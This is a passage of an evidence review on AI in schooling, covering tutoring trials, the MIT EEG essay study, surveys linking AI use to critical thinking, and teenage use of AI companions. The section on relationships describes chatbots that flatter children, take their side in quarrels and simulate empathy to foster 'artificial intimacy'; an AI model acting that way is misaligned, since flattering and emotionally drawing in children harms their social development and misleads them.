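Pupils who were behind in maths were already scheduled for a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend that session on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included practice software without a chatbot.

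On the district's regular maths test, pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year. The difference was 0.02 in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. These averages include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The estimated effect of participating for the full second year is 0.14, about half the effect of a typical human tutoring programme.

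Khan Academy's exercises could account for the whole gain. Research on the same platform without Khanmigo found that an hour of practice raises scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and by 0.0086 in the classrooms that use the time best. Pupils in the chosen grades averaged about 11.2 hours in the second year, which gives this range:

11.2 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05

11.2 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.10

The actual gain of 0.08 falls within that range. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so this doesn't prove that Khanmigo contributed nothing.

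Message records from the second year suggest why Khanmigo may have contributed little. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the exercises where she made a mistake. Of all the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, 13% were minimal replies such as "idk", and 9% had nothing to do with maths. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

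In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically. Pupils wrote no more often than before, so a failure to notice the button probably doesn't explain the low use. LA School Report describes a Stanford study that also found low use of another AI tutoring programme. Students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

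Pupils in Sierra Leone used AI much more because their teachers built lessons around it. Google and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, randomly assigned half of 48 maths classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions. The trial involved 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks in late 2025, teachers in these classrooms used Guided Learning in half their maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it on a shared device using prompts the teacher had written, and the class then discussed their findings. Over two thirds of the pupils got at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for.

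On tests that an outside company wrote and ran, the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than classes with ordinary lessons. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google & Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, on the assumption that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

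Stronger pupils benefited more. For each standard deviation that a pupil started above the average, the effect rose by 0.195:

one standard deviation above average: 0.258 + 0.195 ≈ 0.45

one standard deviation below average: 0.258 − 0.195 ≈ 0.06

The trial tested Gemini, devices, pair work and a lesson plan together, so it can't show how much of the result was due to the AI. Google helped run the trial of its own product, although outside testing and a plan registered in advance limited its ability to choose flattering results.

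Students can also use an AI tutor at the expense of other study. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course's online platform by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

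Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls this an important study but questions its main result. Course grades usually depend on who is marking, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict ones could shift the average. Engagement is also hard to judge, because students who take their questions to a tutor may visit the course platform less without studying less.

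Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts a study in which an AI assistant hurt college students' grades with one in which a little AI-supported maths practice may have helped struggling middle-schoolers. The results may differ because a remedial session fixes how long pupils work, while college students decide how long to study and can use a chatbot instead of reading.

### What AI adds to ordinary software

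To isolate the AI's effect, researchers need to compare the same software with and without the AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), using NUMI, a maths practice platform they built for the purpose. In spring 2026, nearly 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County used NUMI during one class period and took a short test about a week later.

The platform randomly gave pupils either an AI tutor or only the usual videos, feedback and worked solutions. It also randomly assigned some pupils a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The researchers expected the rule to give pupils a reason to understand the AI's explanations, because copying one answer would not help them answer the next question.

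Pupils with the AI worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On the test a week later, the AI made no significant difference overall. The best result was for pupils with both the AI and the mastery rule, who scored about three percentage points higher than pupils with the rule alone on the question that matched their first exercise.

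Even that gain was only marginally significant. The researchers compared several groups on several questions, which made it more likely that one comparison would look promising by chance. FutureEd, an education think tank, adds that the benefit appeared mainly on the easiest fraction questions, those most like the ones pupils had practised. Still, the gain came from one 50-minute session, and small gains could add up over a year if they lasted.

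The mastery rule by itself raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not clearly improve results on the later test. Progress inside the software was a poor measure of learning, as the practice marks were in Turkey.

### Hints or answers

Later trials show that the rule suggested by the Turkish results, that a chatbot for students should withhold answers, is too simple. Walker and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students AI feedback on their work. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement and hints. Those who got the answer at once scored higher on the final test.

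The two results may be compatible. Students in the American trial got answers as feedback on a task they had already submitted, so they could learn by comparing the answer with their own attempt. Students with GPT Base could ask for the solution before trying the problem, which let them skip the attempt.

Delaying students' access to a chatbot doesn't reliably help, though. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin two economics texts to study in 25 minutes. Those with a chatbot outperformed those with only the texts, and those who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone for ten minutes first.

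Plain ChatGPT has also helped some students learn. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, using either generative AI or traditional resources. In tests without AI, the AI group knew more about the topic, both immediately and a week later. Students who mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

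Fewer such trials involve schoolchildren. Kao and colleagues (2025) assigned 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan to science activities with ChatGPT's study mode, with feedback from classmates or with neither. The study-mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. Winthrop doubts that students would choose a study mode, and the trial didn't test this because the researchers assigned it.

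In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026), 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. Yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which students say AI helps them understand their work.

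### AI for tutors and teachers

Tutor CoPilot is software that suggests what human tutors might say next during online maths sessions, and pupils don't interact with it directly. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from American schools that serve many poor families. Pupils whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The gains were largest for pupils of inexperienced and lower-rated tutors. According to Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, tutors with the software asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

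In a British trial with 165 pupils in five schools, an AI drafted messages and a human tutor checked them before sending. According to *Launched*, the company Eedi's own account, tutors approved 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. Over seven weeks, pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote everything themselves. The pupils believed they were talking to a person, so the result may not apply when children know the tutor is software.

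Giving AI to classroom teachers has had worse effects. Sungu and colleagues (2026) ran a one-semester trial with 193 teachers and about 2,800 pupils in grades 5 to 12 at a chain of private schools in Turkey. They offered a general AI assistant to a random half of the teachers. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the pupils about it. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell for pupils of weaker teachers.

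Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may have been using AI as a "material generating machine", with too little checking. Walker and colleagues caution that the trial doesn't prove this was the cause. The contrast with Tutor CoPilot is still useful, because that tool suggested a single next step that the tutor had to use with a pupil, while the teachers' AI could produce a whole worksheet. The English trial of lesson planning with ChatGPT doesn't resolve the question, because it did not set out to measure pupils' learning.

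### Why averages can mislead

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average effect. This works well when the studies test much the same thing. AI trials differ so much that the average can be close to meaningless. Four of the trials above reported these effects, in standard deviations:

| Trial | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rori in Ghana | 0.36 |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | 0.26 |
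| Khanmigo in Tennessee | 0.06 |
| Course tutor at an American university | −0.37 |

The simple average of the four effects is 0.08. A head teacher who relied on it would expect any AI tutor to help slightly, but two of the four helped a good deal and one did harm. A meta-analysis would give more weight to the more precise studies, but it would still combine products as different as a WhatsApp maths tutor and a university course assistant.

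The choice of test matters even more. A meta-analyst who uses the practice marks from Turkey will record GPT Base as a great success, and one who uses the test will record it as a failure. Averaging the two gives a gain of about 15%, for a tool that left students worse at maths:

(48 − 17) ÷ 2 = 15.5

Short studies are cheap to run, so there are many of them, and their narrow tests tend to produce large effects. A pooled average can therefore mostly reflect what students remember after an hour, while readers take it as a forecast for a school year. Only a few of the papers in Stanford's review test more than a brief intervention, and none establishes that gains last.

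Walker and colleagues avoid these problems by describing the studies without pooling them. But readers of such a review can make the opposite mistake of treating "no significant difference" as "no effect". One of the German trials had 50 participants. With 25 in each group, this is the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant:

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.55

An effect twice as large as the one in Sierra Leone could have gone undetected.

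### Whether trials are too slow

In *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, published on Brookings' website, Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue that traditional trials don't suit AI. Trials are designed for stable products, they say, but developers keep changing their models, so the results may describe a version that no longer exists. They want researchers to start with quick tests of how a tool changes behaviour, then improve the tool, and run large trials only once it is stable.

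The Khanmigo trial partly supports them. Researchers could have learned within weeks that pupils rarely wrote to the tutor, and Khan Academy could have redesigned it before anyone spent two years measuring test scores. By the time the results appeared, Khan Academy had planned a version that starts conversations itself.

But a bad tool can also pass a quick test of behaviour. GPT Base would have passed a test of whether students solved more problems, and NUMI's AI one of whether pupils recovered from mistakes. Only later tests without AI showed that GPT Base did harm and that NUMI's AI had little effect on learning. Quick tests can still be randomised. Alicea and McCormick recommend A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a product, so they disagree with defenders of trials mainly about the size and timing of experiments and what they should measure.

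A trial can also be fairly quick. The Sierra Leone trial ran from October to December 2025, and its results came out in May 2026. Google replaced the Gemini model partway through, and the researchers let classes use the new one because they were testing a way of teaching with Gemini that could outlast any particular model.

Teachers can run even shorter trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes four-week trials in English secondary schools of Medly, an AI tutor for science revision. Teachers gave the tests, while an online platform assigned pupils at random and analysed the results. Four weeks is long enough to find out whether pupils revise one topic better, but too short to detect a gradual loss of independence.

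Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes that school districts adopt AI tools in stages. A district would first try a tool in a few classrooms for a semester, with an independent evaluation lasting 8 to 12 weeks. If the tool met preset targets for learning and fairness, perhaps 5% of students would use it the next semester. The whole district would adopt it only after two positive evaluations in a row, typically 30 months after the start.

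Requiring two successes would screen out most useless tools. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing one evaluation by luck, and the evaluations are independent, its chance of passing both is only a quarter of one percent. The price is that good tools fail more often. If a good tool has an 80% chance of passing each time, it passes both only 64% of the time:

0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

The evaluations would also need comparison groups, because most pupils improve over a semester anyway and a tool could meet its target without having helped. 30 months is longer than the Khanmigo trial, so the proposal would do more to limit the damage from bad tools than to address the complaint about speed.

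### Narrow use and wide use

No trial has randomly assigned some children to have unrestricted use of chatbots at home and others to have none. The best evidence about widespread use comes from Rismanchian and colleagues, who analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform for students from grade 5 to college. They compared problems written as text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter.

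After ChatGPT came out, older students began to spend less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% compared with the graph problems. If students had previously got 70% right, this fall would bring them down to about 64%:

odds before = 0.70 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.33

odds after = 2.33 × 0.75 = 1.75

share correct after = 1.75 ÷ (1 + 1.75) ≈ 0.64

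The pandemic and smartphones can't easily explain this, because they should have affected both kinds of problem. Together with the results for GPT Base, the study supports Brookings' warning that students learn less when a chatbot does their practice. The warning applies less well to general-purpose chatbots as such, since undergraduates who used them to study new material learned more than those without AI.

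The case for narrow use is strongest where a teacher planned the lesson, as in Sierra Leone, or a tutor decided what to do with the AI's advice, as with Tutor CoPilot. Careful design was not enough by itself. Students who used GPT Tutor did no better than those who used textbooks, Khanmigo added no clear benefit to ordinary practice software, and the university's course tutor may have lowered grades. Brookings is right that the benefits come mostly from narrow use, but many narrow tools produce little benefit.

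The trials also don't establish the lasting damage to development that Brookings fears. The harm they found was mostly in the material students had practised with AI, and the longest gap between AI use and a later test was 45 days. Three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), which Rismanchian and colleagues cite, are a partial exception. People who had used AI for maths and reading tasks were less persistent when they later had to work without it. A loss of persistence could affect subjects in which a child never used AI, but researchers would have to follow children for much longer to find out whether it lasts.

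## Brain recordings, correlations and text analysis

The trials didn't establish that AI does lasting harm to thinking, but people who claim it does often use metaphors such as "cognitive debt" and "cognitive atrophy". "Cognitive debt" comes from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Cunningham compared immature code to a debt in 1992 because a team that ships it early saves time now but has more work later. *PAUSE* (2026) traces "cognitive atrophy" to a 2024 paper, where it meant the gradual weakening of judgment in people who habitually accept what a chatbot tells them.

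The debt metaphor implies that harm comes later, and the atrophy metaphor implies that people have lost ability they once had. To support either claim, researchers have to test people again after they have stopped using the tool.

### The MIT essay experiment

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of "cognitive debt" to essay writing. The team, based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, studied 54 adults aged 18 to 39, with an average age of about 23, from five universities around Boston. Nobody under 18 took part, yet Time reported that chatbots could harm learning "especially for younger users".

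The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to each of three groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use Google with its AI answers turned off, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions over four months, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support.

While they wrote, participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded voltage changes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers calculated how strongly the signal at each electrode seemed to influence the signals at the others, which they called connectivity. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools. Total connectivity was 34% to 48% lower in the Google group, depending on the frequency of the brain waves, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group.

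After each session, an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. These are the numbers who could not do so correctly, out of 18 in each group:

| Session | ChatGPT | Google | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers assigned the tools at random, so they can attribute the striking result from the first session to the tools. But participants didn't know in that session that they would have to quote their essays. Once they expected the question, most ChatGPT users could answer it, so they were apparently able to memorise their text but had no reason to in the first session. With groups of 18, the remaining gap of six to two in the third session could be due to chance.

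Quoting is also a narrow test, because a student can understand her argument without remembering a sentence word for word. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have tested understanding better, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the MIT team didn't report the answers. They add that the Google group quoted as well as the group without tools. If a person's cognitive debt grew with the amount of work she handed over, the Google group should have scored between the ChatGPT group and the group without tools.

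### What lower connectivity means

Lower brain connectivity during a ChatGPT session suggests that people worked differently, and perhaps less hard, while a chatbot was writing for them. It doesn't show that their ability to think had weakened, just as a recording of someone's leg muscles working less in a lift than on the stairs wouldn't show that her legs had become weaker.

Higher connectivity isn't always better. Kosmyna told *Nature*, in an article Scientific American republished as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more brain activity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret low connectivity in two ways. When ChatGPT users' connectivity fell as they got used to the task, the researchers called this consistent with "neural efficiency", but they called low connectivity "under-engagement" when former ChatGPT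 users later wrote without the tool. Either description could be right, but the recordings alone aren't enough to tell which.

Stanković and colleagues also question the statistics, calculating that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100, still nearly twice as many as took part.

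They also object that the MIT team made a very large number of comparisons without explaining clearly how it corrected for them. With 32 electrodes there are 1,024 possible pairings. If the tools made no difference at all and nobody corrected for the number of tests, the usual 5% threshold would still produce this many "significant" results for each type of brain wave:

1,024 × 0.05 ≈ 51

Chance alone should produce about 26 connections favouring each group. For the slowest waves, the researchers found 78 connections that were stronger without tools and 31 that were stronger with ChatGPT. The 31 are close to what chance would produce, but the 78 are well above it. This comparison is rough, because neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping signals. It suggests that the overall difference between the groups is real, but that findings about individual connections deserve little trust.

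Other laboratories have found similar effects. *The extended hollowed mind*, a review article, cites EEG research in which people using chatbots had weaker theta waves at the front of the head, a sign of a lighter load on working memory. The review acknowledges that this may reflect greater efficiency. But it wrongly describes the MIT result as a 55% reduction in "cortical activity". The MIT team measured how signals were coordinated and left measuring their strength for future work.

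Eye-tracking is another way to check whether people make less effort. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* describes a planned trial in which college students write with or without ChatGPT while a computer records their eye movements and pupil size. The trial could confirm that writing with a chatbot takes less effort, but it would not test for lasting harm either.

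### The fourth session

Kosmyna and colleagues looked for cognitive debt in an optional fourth session, which only 18 people attended. Nine who had always used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and nine who had always written unaided now used ChatGPT. They all chose from topics they had already written about.

The former ChatGPT users had lower connectivity than the group without tools had in its second and third sessions, but higher connectivity than that group had in its first. The first session is the fairer comparison because it was that group's first time writing unaided in the experiment, as this session was for the former ChatGPT users. By that standard, three sessions with ChatGPT had left no visible deficit. But the former ChatGPT users had the advantage of already knowing the topic and the laboratory routine, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were unharmed.

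Returning to an old topic also complicates the results. The neuroscientist Adam Green told Nature that rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. The MIT team was concerned that former ChatGPT users reused phrases from their earlier sessions, which the group without tools had not done, but that group had written on a new topic each time and had no earlier essay to reuse. The researchers needed another group that wrote about the same topic twice without any tools.

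Stanković and colleagues noticed that the quoting results from this session are contradictory. In the results section, seven of the nine people using ChatGPT that day failed to produce a quotation, compared with one of the nine writing alone. In the discussion, the seven who failed are the former ChatGPT users, who were writing alone. The first version would be evidence against a debt, because people who had relied on ChatGPT for months could quote their work as soon as they wrote it themselves. The second would be the study's best evidence for a debt.

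Human teachers and an AI judge both gave high marks to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone, so any cognitive debt these participants had was not visible in their grades.

Kosmyna and colleagues nevertheless write that cognitive debt causes long-term harm, including less critical inquiry and greater vulnerability to manipulation, though they tested neither. In her Brookings article on stunting, Winthrop describes what appears to be the same study and quotes this list of harms, but she presents these predictions about people as findings about the participants' essays.

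The MIT researchers were more careful when they spoke to the press. Kosmyna and Hauptmann's *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025) asks journalists not to use words like "dumb", "harm" and "brain damage", and says that peer review had only just begun. Kosmyna told Nature that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes people's thinking in the long term. These statements came before the published criticism and don't address its statistical points. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills".

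### Gerlich's survey

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people of different ages and levels of education to look for links between their use of AI tools and their critical-thinking skills. *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Gerlich found weaker skills among frequent users, and that the link was particularly strong among younger people.

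Winthrop appears to cite this survey in her Brookings article. She correctly writes that AI use "was associated with" lower scores, but she offers this association as evidence that heavy reliance on AI can harm thinking, which it doesn't establish.

Suppose that 100 people take a reasoning test before chatbots exist. Half score 60 and half score 80. When chatbots arrive, 40 of the low scorers become heavy users because they find reasoning hard, and so do 10 of the high scorers. Nobody's ability changes. If a researcher now tests everyone again, she gets these averages:

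heavy users = (40 × 60 + 10 × 80) ÷ 50 = 64

everyone else = (10 × 60 + 40 × 80) ÷ 50 = 76

Heavy users score 12 points lower, although AI has done nothing to them. This is reverse causation, because weak reasoning led to AI use.

A third factor could produce the same averages. Suppose the low scorers all left school early and use chatbots more because of their jobs. Schooling then explains both their scores and their AI use. The researcher could discover this by comparing people with the same education, since the gap would disappear. To rule out reverse causation, she would need scores from before people started using AI, which a survey carried out afterwards wouldn't include.

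Gerlich also proposed that cognitive offloading explains the link, so that people who use AI more hand over more of their thinking and therefore think less well. But survey answers that fit this explanation would also fit the reverse, in which people who think less well hand over more of their thinking and so use AI more.

The journal corrected the article in September 2025. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaces a table that had duplicated another one by mistake, and he states that his conclusions are unaffected. The new table concerns what he calls "deep thinking activities", and it allows a reader to calculate how much of the variation in them goes with education:

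1,053.7 ÷ (1,053.7 + 0.04 + 0.8 + 164.9) ≈ 0.86

Education accounts for about 86% of the variation in deep thinking activities, and age accounts for 7% by a similar calculation. These activities are not the same as critical-thinking scores, but education is clearly a serious candidate for the third factor. The 86% figure is surprisingly high, because people with the same schooling usually give very different answers in surveys. It would be worth having other researchers check the raw data.

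Even if AI did cause the low scores, a single survey couldn't show atrophy, because a person who scores 64 may have fallen from 76 or may always have scored 64.

### Similar essays and creative writers

Researchers have also looked for harm in what people write. *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.'s Effects on Creativity*, an opinion article in The New York Times, describes two studies by Green's team at Georgetown University. In one, essays written by people offered up to eight times as many new ideas as essays written by AI.

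The team took about 2,200 college admissions essays, some by applicants and some by GPT-4, and counted how many new ideas each additional essay added to the collection. The human advantage grew as the researchers added more essays, so the "eight times" figure depends partly on the size of the collection.

A small example shows how a group can lose ideas while each of its members seems to gain. Ten students write about courage. Working alone, each has three ideas that everyone else also has and two of her own. With a chatbot, each has five shared ideas and one of her own:

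ideas in the class without the chatbot = 3 + 10 × 2 = 23

ideas in the class with the chatbot = 5 + 10 × 1 = 15

Each essay now contains six ideas instead of five, so a teacher who read only one would think it had improved. After reading all ten, the teacher would find them repetitive, and the class would have less to discuss. This is a real loss, but it doesn't mean any student has become less creative. A student who wrote alone the next day might again have two ideas of her own.

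The comparison with GPT-4 also used essays written by the AI, so it applies more directly to students who hand in a chatbot's work than to those who write their own drafts and ask a chatbot to criticise them.

Green's other study compared real applicants' personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release, covering more than 370,000 students. The later essays had more varied and colourful language but fewer creative ideas, yet human judges rated them as more creative. With so many essays, chance is unlikely to explain these differences. But different students applied each year, and other things changed too. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which may have affected what applicants wrote about.

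Search engines, like chatbots, can make people's work more similar. In the MIT experiment, the Google group often wrote about homelessness in their essays on philanthropy, apparently because of their search results. But generative AI can have a stronger effect. *PAUSE* cites a study in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid, and often copied elements from the AI's pictures.

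To show that a writer has lost creativity, researchers would have to measure her ideas before she used AI, let her use it for some months, and then have her write without it. They would also need a comparison group that never used AI, because a student's writing changes over a school year even without it.

### Children and changes over time

Rismanchian and colleagues' study of an online maths platform covers the longest period and includes children. By the third quarter of 2025, the time students spent on text problems had fallen by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, relative to graph problems, with no detectable change in grade 5.

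This pattern probably reflects older students' greater freedom to use chatbots. It also means the study shows no sign of harm among the youngest children, who have the most to lose under Brookings' theory.

The evidence that students learned less comes from a different group. The 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer was on a test that American colleges use to place new students in maths courses, so it doesn't measure what children in middle or high school learned. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 2% to 44%. When nobody supervised the test, the odds rose by 85%, which strongly suggests that some students were using AI during it.

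Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe AI use directly or follow individual students from practice to the test. Each quarter's figures come from whoever was using the platform at the time. The figures can therefore show that new students know less than earlier students did, but not that any student's ability fell. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

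Some research on younger children helps show how they use AI but is too small to establish whether their imagination grew or declined. *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking*, a review, includes a Chinese study in which researchers observed and interviewed 18 pupils aged 9 to 11 who used image generators in art projects. It also includes Indonesian research, based mainly on interviews with teachers, in which ChatGPT made pupils more confident about writing stories but raised worries about dependence.

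Much of the wider research concerns adults, so it may not apply to children. Medical and other health students are one of the largest groups in *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies*, a review of studies from around the world.

### Decline or lost practice

None of these studies measured a child's thinking before and after a period of AI use, so they don't support the Brookings report's term "cognitive decline". They fit better with the simpler idea that people remember and learn less from work they didn't do.

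On this point, the MIT quoting results agree with the English trial of note-taking, and the maths platform data agree with the Turkish trial of GPT Base.

The trials conflict with the broader claim that using AI weakens thinking. Undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes' trial learned more with generative AI. Taiwanese tenth-graders who used ChatGPT's study mode scored highest on critical thinking, though Gerlich's correlation might lead us to expect the opposite. But both results could hold even if AI harms students who simply copy answers.

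Press reports sometimes describe lost practice or effort as damage to the brain. Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, reports on an experiment in which people struggled with maths problems after losing access to an AI assistant. Ten minutes of AI use is hardly long enough for an ability to deteriorate. The participants may have stopped trying as hard, or they may have missed the practice they would have got from solving the earlier problems themselves.

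## Evidence on relationships, emotions and trust

The Brookings report argues that children who turn to chatbots instead of people lose practice at getting along with others, much as a child who lets a chatbot do her maths loses practice at maths. It also argues that AI is damaging trust between teachers and students.

### How a chatbot could weaken social skills

A thirteen-year-old who has quarrelled with her best friend could ring another friend, but he may be busy or tell her that she was in the wrong. A chatbot replies at once, at any hour, and will probably take her side. She feels better without having to hear the other girl's account, apologise or wait for tempers to cool. If she handles most quarrels this way, she gets little practice at making up. Disagreements then become harder to bear, which gives her another reason to go back to the chatbot.

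The report warns of "artificial intimacy", in which a child feels close to software that only imitates a caring person. Chatbots encourage this feeling through "banal deception", which is small and routine. Roytburg (2026), in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, explains that they simulate empathy by using pronouns such as "I" and "me". A child can know that she is talking to software and still be comforted by the words "I understand how you feel".

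A chatbot's tendency to agree with children matters as much as its wording. In Winthrop's dishwashing example, the chatbot sympathises with the complaining child, but a friend would not. She told NPR that if children build their social skills largely with agreeable chatbots, they find it "very uncomfortable" when somebody disagrees. Futurism quotes a panellist who told the researchers that relationships require negotiation and patience, and that people learn empathy "when we misunderstand and recover".

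Children lose social practice if talking to a chatbot replaces time with other people, such as phoning a friend, but not if it replaces watching videos. A chatbot's flattery might also change what children expect of others, even if they see their friends as much as before. Researchers can study the first effect by asking children how they spend their time, but they need experiments to study the second.

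### How many children use AI companions

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), which surveyed 1,030 American high-school students in summer 2025. Of these students, 42% said that they "or a friend" had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 19% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI. This wording is narrower than the "someone they know" in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), but it still produces much larger figures than a question about the student alone.

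Common Sense Media did ask teenagers only about themselves. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, describe its survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 9% used an AI companion as a friend or best friend. This is compatible with the 42%. If 9% of students do so, and each student has five friends and knows what they all do, a student will answer "no" only when none of the six uses AI this way:

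share answering "yes" = 1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43

The match is partly luck, since friends often share habits and don't tell each other everything. The same calculation works badly for romance. Robb and Mann found that 8% of teenagers used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions, which implies about 39% in the other survey, but the actual figure was 19%. Teenagers may hide this use from their friends, or they may flirt with a chatbot without calling it a relationship.

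Robb and Mann's best-known figure is that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. Their other figures show how few of them used it as a substitute for a person:

| Use of AI companions | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Have ever used one | 72% |
| Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Use one daily | 13% |
| Use one for any social purpose, including practising conversation | 33% |
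| Use one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Use one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Use one for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

The 72% is high partly because the survey's definition covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions. Users' most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Fewer than one in ten chose feeling less lonely.

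In its slides, Brookings cites Common Sense Media for the claim that one in three American teenagers like talking to an AI friend at least as much as talking to a human. The claim seems to come from a question on which 21% of teenagers said conversations with AI companions were about as satisfying as those with real friends, and 10% said they were more satisfying. The other two thirds preferred talking to their friends. Robb and Mann asked all respondents this question, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so some of the answers were guesses.

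Among teenagers who use AI companions, 80% said they spent more time with friends than with the companions, and 6% said the opposite. This suggests that companions haven't taken over most users' social lives, but it doesn't show whether users spend less time with friends than they used to.

Newer surveys give a similar picture. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world. According to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. These groups must overlap:

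33% + 93% − 100% = 26%

At least 26% of the young people therefore had both friends and a companion, which is about four in five of those with a companion.

American teenagers are about as likely as adults to have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 10% of adults had done so by February 2026, compared with 12% of teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey. Pew also found that 4% of adults had used one for companionship.

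Common Sense Media asked a broader question for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and got a much higher figure. It found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or about 32% of all children that age, had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems. "Personal problems" could include asking how to word a text message. When the survey asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

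### Loneliness and AI use

Children who use AI more often are lonelier. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users were slightly less happy, at 7.9 on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with 8.5 for children who never used it.

The same data can be turned around to ask how many lonely children use AI every day. Daily users are 24% of all children, and combining the figures for each level of use gives a total of about 44% who feel lonely:

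daily users among lonely children = (0.24 × 0.54) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 29%

daily users among other children = (0.24 × 0.46) ÷ 0.56 ≈ 20%

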